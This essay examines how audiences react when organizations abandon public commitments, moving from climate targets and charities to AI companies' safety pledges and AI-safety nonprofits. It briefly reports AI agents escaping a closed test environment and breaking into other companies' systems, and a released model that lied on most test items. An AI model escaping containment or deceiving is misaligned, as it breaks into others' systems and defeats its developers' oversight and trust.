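When 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

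Jiang and colleagues could use companies' own emissions data to calculate the results for some of the vanished targets, and 63 per cent of these would have failed, although some companies may have dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. Only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic isn't the main explanation.

Jiang and colleagues compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them, and found no significant difference in how share prices, trading, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings changed. The lack of reaction did not seem to be because the targets were unusually ambitious, because investors had already seen the failure coming or because of the pandemic. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

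This comparison should have exaggerated the audience cost. The companies that failed had also cut their emissions less than those that succeeded, so anyone who cared about the climate had a second reason to penalize them. With only 88 failures, though, a small penalty would have been easy to miss. The selection problem applies here too, since some of the companies that met their targets may have done so because they expected to be punished for failing.

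Announcing a target, however, brought better media coverage and higher environmental ratings, though no rise in the share price. Jiang and colleagues call the combination a "free lunch". Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues think these companies may have noticed that nobody was checking. In the signalling models, too, insincere actors make the same promises as sincere ones when the penalty for breaking a promise is small.

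Companies that admitted missing their targets were more likely to receive media coverage. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 companies with failed targets, and 26 of those companies admitted the failure. Three of the 26 (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), or about one in nine, made the news, while none of the other 52 did. After articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 per cent and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent relative to what would normally be expected, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Share prices often move that much in two weeks for unrelated reasons, so these cases are only suggestive.

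Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or charge for carbon emissions, perhaps because companies there had more to lose from failing openly. They disappeared less often in countries with a freer press, and among companies whose emissions already attracted media attention. More pressure therefore doesn't always make companies more honest, and scrutiny of a particular company may help more than a general disclosure rule.

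### Retailers that dropped diversity programs

Customers can react strongly when a reversal is public and somebody organizes the response. The American retailer Target ended several diversity programs in January 2025, and activists called for a boycott. Sales at its established stores and online fell 3.8 per cent in the following quarter. Its chief executive named the reaction to the announcement as one cause, along with tariffs and weak consumer confidence.

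Walmart had retreated from similar programs two months earlier, and its comparable American sales rose by 4.5 per cent over roughly the same period. Target had emphasized its commitments more after the police murder of George Floyd in its home city in 2020, so its customers may have felt more deceived, as the false-signalling account would predict. But Walmart sells far more groceries than Target, and people keep buying groceries when they are worried about money. The difference in sales is therefore a poor estimate of the audience cost.

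### Donors

Some of the most visible cases of people acting on their disapproval involve charities. In early 2012 the public learned that Susan G. Komen, an American breast cancer charity, was ending most of its grants to Planned Parenthood, which offers abortions as well as cancer screening. After an outcry, Komen reversed the decision within days. Its income fell by roughly a fifth in the next financial year. In March 2014 the American branch of World Vision, an evangelical aid charity, announced that it would employ Christians in same-sex marriages, but withdrew the policy two days later. Its president said that it had lost about 10,000 child sponsorships because of the episode.

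Unlike survey respondents, these donors gave up something real. But their first complaint was about the policy itself. Many of World Vision's supporters would have objected just as strongly if it had always employed people in same-sex marriages, or would never have donated. Komen first angered supporters of Planned Parenthood and then, by reversing, opponents of abortion. Some donors may have left because the charity no longer seemed committed to any position, which would be an inconsistency cost, but it is impossible to tell from the accounts which donors these were.

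Donors may have reason to be stricter than customers. *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs: When Virtue Is Not Enough* (2012), edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein, argues that people tend to believe international non-governmental organizations because they assume these groups are virtuous, and that groups which can't rely on this assumption need other support, such as outside checks. A shopper can still judge a retailer by its goods, but a donor who pays for work in another country usually can't inspect the result, so if she stops trusting the charity's motives she has little else to judge it by.

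### Who notices, who acts and for how long

| Audience | How it usually learns of a reversal | What researchers or the organization observed |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | From rival politicians and the news | Lower ratings of politicians, mostly imaginary ones; mixed evidence from real votes |
| Investors and rating agencies | From the company's own reports | No general reaction to missed climate targets |
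| Customers | From news coverage and boycott campaigns | Falling sales at Target, rising sales at Walmart |
| Donors | From news coverage and other supporters | Lost income at Komen and canceled sponsorships at World Vision |

Survey respondents punish a reversal fairly reliably, but the researcher has told them about it. Investors and rating agencies reacted very little to missed climate targets, even though they are paid to notice them. They may not have cared about the promise, or may have thought the failure too small to affect profits. Donors and customers reacted more, but Komen, World Vision and Target are well known because the reaction was large. The many charities and retailers that changed course without losing donors or customers didn't make the news.

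Researchers know least about how long a penalty lasts. Doherty and colleagues found that respondents were more forgiving of a change made twenty years earlier, but those respondents were hearing of it for the first time, and nobody followed the same voters for twenty years. Fritz cites other researchers' warning that a reputation for hypocrisy may be permanent, because followers can seldom check whether they misjudged a leader.

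How soon an audience can act also matters. Voters have to wait for the next election, but a monthly donor can cancel the same afternoon and may never get round to signing up again, even once she is no longer angry.

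## AI companies that kept or dropped public commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to Superalignment, a new research team set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The team was to use it over four years. AI companies seldom put a number on a safety promise, but only insiders could see whether the team was getting its share.

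The promise was also limited to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the team would be entitled to 4 per cent of it.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed people familiar with the team then told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the pledged 20 per cent. OpenAI had not announced or explained any change to the pledge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

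The clearest reaction came from staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August that nearly half of the company's roughly thirty people working on the long-term dangers of AI had gone. Investors showed no sign of minding, and valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October, up from about $86 billion early in the year.

The broken pledge was one of several possible reasons for Sutskever and Leike to leave. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman was reinstated. Leike disagreed with the company's priorities, and a researcher who can't get computing power may resign even if nobody promised him any. The pledge probably made matters worse by attracting people who would not otherwise have joined, and it gave reporters a figure to check.

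### Anthropic's promise to pause

Leike went to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic had made a stricter promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

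Anthropic drew attention to this promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, where it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

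Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses or delays | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required before Anthropic goes further | Recommended for the whole industry |
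| Anthropic's own safety plans | Conditions for building the next model | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic will delay in two situations, both involving models that could produce two years of recent AI progress in one. If it has such a model and clearly leads the field, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell if either situation applies. It kept its existing protections, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

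Anthropic argued mainly that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but further studies had not shown that it was high. The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could achieve the strongest security standards alone.

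Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argued that if Anthropic paused before it could convince others of the danger, people would mostly think it was raising a false alarm. He also thought that waiting until the last moment to drop the promise would encourage rivals to abandon their own promises as soon as those became inconvenient.

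Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He expected companies to try hard to meet standards they had set in public, because falling short would be embarrassing. He thinks this partly worked. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with certain weapons than it would have without something like the policy. But meeting the standards for more powerful models might have meant pausing for years. The prospect of embarrassment made the company spend money and staff time on safeguards but was too weak to make it stop competing. Schelling's buyer was in the same position when he staked only $500 on not raising his offer.

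Critics disputed the argument about competitors. Mowshowitz pointed out that the old escape clause depended on a rival reaching a dangerous threshold, whereas now Anthropic could be the first to cross one. He also quoted a commenter who objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political support for a pause as outside its control when its own leaders had helped to discourage that support. Williams and Freund broadly accepted the company's reasoning but thought it obliged Anthropic to push harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company that sincerely believed the argument about competitors would make such a call, although calling for a joint pause requires far less sacrifice than pausing alone.

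The new policy is unlikely to have been a response to the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, although it came out in the same week. Some people suspected that it was, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been able to see something close to the final text for at least three months.

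### Who held the change against Anthropic

Time reported that Anthropic was dropping its central safety pledge, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dialing back its commitments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the change was not "any kind of U-turn" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The angriest response came from people who follow AI safety closely. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about AI and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones.

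In his reply, Thomas agreed that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he rejected the charge about regulation, because the company had hoped that a working example would help governments write such promises into law.

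Habryka was angry even though he thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, so disagreement with the new policy can't fully explain his anger. He wanted the company to stop building more powerful models, but said that stopping merely because of the old policy would be the wrong move. He objected that Anthropic had gained people's goodwill with a promise it then broke, which fits the finding that people resent hypocrites for taking credit they haven't earned.

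Others had already doubted Anthropic's commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had doubted that the company would pause until its safety measures were good enough. In May 2025, the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had criticized an earlier change to the policy. Like voters who expect politicians to break their word, these people had less reason to feel cheated.

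Anthropic's critics now trust its promises less. When Thomas described the company as "committed" to part of the new policy, Habryka told him the right word was "intending". Anthropic says its promise to match careful competitors may help prevent a race to cut corners, but it can only do so if those competitors believe it.

Two specialists, Williams and Freund, say they first reacted rather negatively but became more positive after looking closely at the new risk reports and published goals. They had always thought a pause was unlikely. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the emphasis on openness but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

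Employees who discussed the change in public mostly defended it, though Thomas said he had felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. Their support is weak evidence that staff didn't mind, because Anthropic's employees owned shares that were rising quickly in value. Unhappy employees also had no other leading AI company to join that was more cautious, whereas OpenAI's researchers in 2024 could move to Anthropic, as Leike did.

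The law imposed no obvious penalty either. To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic had published a separate document before the law took effect, and that document did not include the pause. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, calls the document much thinner and says it attaches no binding precautions to its levels of risk (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Anthropic says it keeps legal requirements separate so that its main policy can focus on the most serious dangers. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million per violation, which equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's level when Gallagher was writing.

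### The same retreat across the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

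The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) let us check whether a group of expert critics punished companies for retreating from their safety pledges. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic still came first, with a C+, the same grade it received in December 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth despite weakening its own pledge, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. No company scored above a C− on preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, according to the index's summary.

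The reviewers had little reason to be lenient, since the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and several of them share its concerns. But the index rates a company's whole safety record, so new risk reports could make up for a dropped pledge. The ranking also doesn't compare a company that broke a promise with an otherwise similar one that never made it. The French company Mistral, for example, received a failing grade, but it differs from Anthropic in many other ways. Mistral also complained that the index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to modify.

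Companies can also avoid their own rules without changing them. According to Gallagher, xAI announced in August 2025 that it would not release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable at cyberattacks. Its framework appeared to require safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' wishes, but OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods.

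An outsider has to study a technical document to dispute either excuse, whereas Anthropic announced and explained its retreat. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would see later changes as dishonorable.

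### Two moves toward caution

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some other model work. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack risk defined in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Altman presented the decision as keeping a promise, saying the company had always planned to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. But OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

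A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if its safeguards were followed. Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two companies in public, so they seemed to have switched positions.

The reaction to OpenAI's decision was largely favorable. Helen Toner, a former board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a real effort and that more researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. If Freedman is right, fear of losing staff pushed the company toward caution, though staff who dislike dangerous models could have had that effect even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

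In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, Axios reported. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. OpenAI could therefore offer the justification that worked best in the survey experiments, which combined new facts with expert agreement.

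The decision is also evidence against Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like these. OpenAI slowed down after its model approached a threshold in the company's policy. But it paused only some of its work, so the slowdown may not have been significant, and it might not have happened without the July incident.

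Anthropic took a similar step three months later. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

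The delay broke no promise. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, not that it never would, and in April it had revised its policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it thought best. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to the size of the delay rather than the change of mind, saying it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

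Investors did not punish Anthropic severely. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and on 4 December they traded about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune. But investors may have thought six weeks was too short to affect profits.

Critics were angry when Anthropic became less cautious in February but broadly welcomed OpenAI's pause in August. Comparing these opposite reversals suggests that much of the anger was disagreement with Anthropic's new policy. The comparison can't show how much, because only the February change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing where to work or whom to support.

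### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic held to another public position at great expense. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but it insisted that the military not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused these restrictions. According to Engadget, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

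In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline, and Amodei publicly refused to back down. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic executives told a court in March that these actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The executives had reason to stress the damage because they were asking the court to stop it, but the potential loss was clearly much larger than the original contract.

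The refusal also won the company support. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Mowshowitz, who had just accused Anthropic of breaking its promises on safety, credited it with standing up for its beliefs, as did the journalist Garrison Lovely in a post condemning the company for abandoning the pause.

We can't tell how much of this support was a reward for consistency. Many people oppose mass surveillance or dislike the Trump administration, and they might have supported Anthropic just as strongly if it had first announced its limits that week. We also can't measure how customers reacted to the end of the pause promise, because a much bigger story about the company came out three days later.

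Nobody could observe whether giving way would have hurt Anthropic even more than holding firm, so the selection problem applies in full. OpenAI is a rough comparison because it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often the next day as the day before, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the agreement. OpenAI said the deal contained limits much like Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff and customers would probably have reacted more strongly if it had surrendered its limits after defending them in public.

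Even so, those losses seem unlikely to have reached several billion dollars in a year unless many researchers or large customers had left. If Anthropic's estimate was realistic and its leaders cared only about money, backing down may well have cost less than refusing. Amodei said the company could not agree to the demand in good conscience. He may have meant it, in which case Anthropic would have stood firm even without fearing how an audience would react.

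Part of the cost may have come from taking a stand in public. In August a federal court in California found that one of the government's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September a divided appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes both rulings. If the California court was right, Anthropic might have avoided some of the punishment by keeping the same limits without publicizing them, which would make that part of the cost similar to a belligerence cost.

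The government had also committed itself in public. Once the Pentagon had set a deadline and Anthropic had rejected it, neither could back down without visibly losing. Schelling had described this kind of deadlock.

Keeping the limits did not satisfy all critics of military AI. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that one. Anthropic had never promised to avoid all military work, so these critics were objecting to its policy rather than to a broken promise.

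### What the share offering can't tell us

Anthropic's sale of shares on 19 November 2026 was the largest in history. It raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported. Private investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, less than two weeks before it dropped its promise to pause. The increase does not by itself show that breaking the promise did the company no harm.

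That conclusion rests on comparing Anthropic after the reversal with Anthropic before it. The comparison should be with an otherwise identical company that had never promised to pause. Anthropic's value more than quadrupled because customers wanted its models and investors expected much larger profits, and it could have risen almost as much even if the reversal had done real damage.

A very large penalty could also go undetected in the share price. If the broken promise had reduced Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the loss would have been about $17.5 billion. But the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day and fell below the offer price within a week, so nobody could pick out a 1 per cent difference.

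Investors are also the audience most likely to welcome the change, because a company that might have to stop training new models for years is a riskier investment than one that can keep going. Suppose that removing this risk raised Anthropic's value by 3 per cent and that doubts about its word lowered it by 1 per cent. The shares would be worth 2 per cent more after the reversal, but investors would have paid even more for a company that had never made the promise.

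Anthropic may have benefited from its promise before breaking it. If the promise helped it recruit researchers in 2023 and 2024, their work would still have raised the company's value in 2026, even if some of them later felt misled. A high share price would then be partly a result of the promise, as with companies that won praise for climate targets they later let lapse.

If rival companies and governments no longer believe what Anthropic says it will do, they will find it harder to agree on a joint slowdown. That loss would not show up in Anthropic's share price. Everyone exposed to the risks of AI would share it, and Anthropic's shareholders would bear only a small part.

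## AI advocacy groups and funders that changed position

Audience costs should be higher for a nonprofit that works on AI risk than for an AI company. Anthropic could anger much of the AI safety community and still sell its models, but a nonprofit has little to sell and may depend on that same small community for donors, future staff and allies.

### One large funder and many small donors

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), in almost all cases it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. A machine-generated wiki page, *Longtermist Funders*, puts its share at about 60 per cent, using figures up to 2024. Another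 large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

These figures are not fully consistent. According to the wiki page, Open Philanthropy spent only about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, less than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI a year later. Either that fund is an exception to the tenfold gap, or the 2024 figure is too low or out of date. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide, but nobody seems to dispute that Open Philanthropy is the largest funder.

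A funder of this size can act alone, unlike the officials Weeks described, who had to trust one another before they could move against a dictator. The funder can simply let a grant expire, without giving a reason or even intending the decision as a punishment.

Concentrated funding also makes a group's possible losses more variable. Suppose a group has 100 donors who give equal amounts, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving if the group changes its position. If they decide independently, the group will very probably lose between 4 and 16 per cent of its income. A group with a single donor who has the same 10 per cent chance of leaving faces the same average loss, but it will lose either nothing or everything. A careful director might accept the first risk but not the second. However, she can call a single donor to ask whether they would leave, which she can't do with a hundred.

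Old statements also cause trouble, because both opponents and allies remember them. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized other people's past forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. A LessWrong reader replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* by citing Yudkowsky's own 2017 even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and a 2022 tweet saying that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky had never published an official forecast, but readers had inferred one from the bet and the tweet. He answered that it was better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things.

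### MIRI turns from research to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has changed course more often than most organizations in the field. It first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such AI safe. It began an ambitious new research program in 2017 and said in 2020 that the program had largely failed.

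MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had found the public more willing to listen than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It added that if one of its old beliefs or strategies turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on".

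Most comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's announcement were warm. One reader called the change "rational, timely, humble", but had been hoping for it for some time, so much of that praise was agreement with the new policy. Another admired the humility it must have taken for one of the original research groups to put policy work first. For this reader the audience cost was negative, because MIRI gained credit for changing its mind that a group that had always campaigned could not have earned.

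The sharpest critic predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would put people off technical research. This is an objection to the policy itself, since it would apply equally to a group that had campaigned from the start. Another commenter accused MIRI of having misrepresented its views in an earlier post. Other readers downvoted the comment, and the commenter apologized for its tone.

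A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter from MIRI (2024) suspected that MIRI's advocacy would be more credible if it emphasized that its founders had originally set out to bring about superhuman AI without worrying about safety. People may well listen more closely to a warning about a technology from someone who once wanted to build it.

Donations, however, are a stronger sign of support than comments because they cost the donor money. In December 2024 MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work, and that it would have to change its plans drastically if too few did. It had time to find out because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Much of this financial security came from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was still mainly a research organization.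 Donors who disliked the new strategy could stop giving but could not take back their earlier gifts.

MIRI repeated the same doubt in late 2025, when it opened its first fundraiser in six years with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) gives the results.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| 155 returning donors | about $1.1 million |
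| 195 new donors | about $0.7 million |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |

The first three rows cover the fundraiser, which fell well short of its target but was still the largest in MIRI's history. Moskovitz then gave more than five times as much as all 350 donors combined. If he had disliked the new strategy and withheld his gift, MIRI would have needed about three more fundraisers of this size to replace it.

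MIRI didn't suffer a financial collapse. Returning donors supplied 62 per cent of the individual donations, so many of its old supporters accepted the change. But MIRI did not report how many former donors had stopped giving. Public concern about AI had also grown, and Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had just published a bestselling book, both of which may have increased donations. A similar group that had always campaigned might have raised more or less in the same month.

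MIRI did lose staff. In June 2024 it announced that its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of how intelligent systems reason and choose, would leave at the end of the month (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and Soares had become pessimistic about whether such work would produce results in time. One of the researchers, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month, and that engaging with the decision and later looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

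The departures were a real loss to MIRI, but its leaders chose to let the researchers go, after considering other arrangements such as making the team a separate group under MIRI's sponsorship. The researchers were not leaving to punish MIRI. Such losses are ordinary when an organization changes direction, and much of this one fell on the employees. The risk of losing their jobs could make staff resist a change of strategy even when no outsider would object to it.

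### A forecast with a year in its title

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might soon automate AI research and, in one ending, kill everyone. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expected the danger to come later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for instance, reported that the group had moved its forecast for when AI would code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s.

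In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that such reports compared different statistics. The year 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, while the new dates were medians (dates by which an event is as likely as not to have happened) or similar figures.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching some milestone in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 45 per cent later or never. Her mode, the most likely single year, is 2027. Her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a two-year delay even if the forecaster had not changed her forecast.

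The two forecasters' medians had moved, but by less than the headlines implied. The table shows the date by which each forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last column applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
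|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | late 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | early 2035 | about mid-2033 |

About three months after the headlines, both forecasters had reversed much of the delay, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again.

The title "AI 2027" drew more criticism than the revisions did. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky said it sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains. A co-author replied that they would probably have changed it if he had complained beforehand. Another reader thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against the group if AI had made dramatic progress by the end of 2027, and calling it "AI 2029" would not have helped if it hadn't.

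These people were arguing about whether the forecast would look wrong, which is a matter of competence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that some readers were annoyed when the year in the title was not the authors' median. Those readers were objecting to an inconsistency between the title and what the authors already believed on the day of publication.

The project seems to have kept its access. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and in July 2026 the group gave its next essay to Axios first, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That essay called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Lifland said the response to *AI 2027* was mostly positive. His main disappointment was that few people had built on it.

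Part of the reason may be that the group never promised a date. It described its forecasts as uncertain, published its reasoning and said it would revise them in either direction. Readers who were told to expect regular changes have little reason to feel deceived by one. The group also never gave up its main claim, that superhuman AI might arrive soon and the world should prepare for it. Announcing that AI was safe after all would have tested its credibility much more.

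### Leaving Epoch AI to automate work

Sometimes people leave their organization when they change sides. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked at the research group Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work. They wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

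Such critics would say the same to any founder with that business plan, so their complaint is mostly a disagreement about policy. A donor who had funded Epoch's research hoping to make AI safer might have a further complaint, having also paid to train people who now wanted to speed up automation. But Epoch itself had not reversed a position. A donor who cut its funding would be punishing it for what its staff did after they left, and other groups might respond by hiring only people whose views seemed unlikely to change.

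### Holding a funder to its old beliefs

Grantees and critics have much less leverage over a funder. Yudkowsky made an unusually direct attempt to hold one to account in his December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI to be decades away and had thought catastrophe unlikely. He cited two reports by its researchers. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra put the median arrival date about thirty years away, and Joe Carlsmith later estimated the risk of catastrophe at around 5 per cent.

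Yudkowsky also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would govern MIRI's chances of a grant, so MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money. If he remembers correctly, the funder could influence what a group argued without threatening anyone. This pressure would not be an audience cost, because it would depend on a group's current views, however long the group had held them. A grantee would still have a reason to keep quiet if evidence led it away from the funder's view, and to announce the change if evidence led it toward that view.

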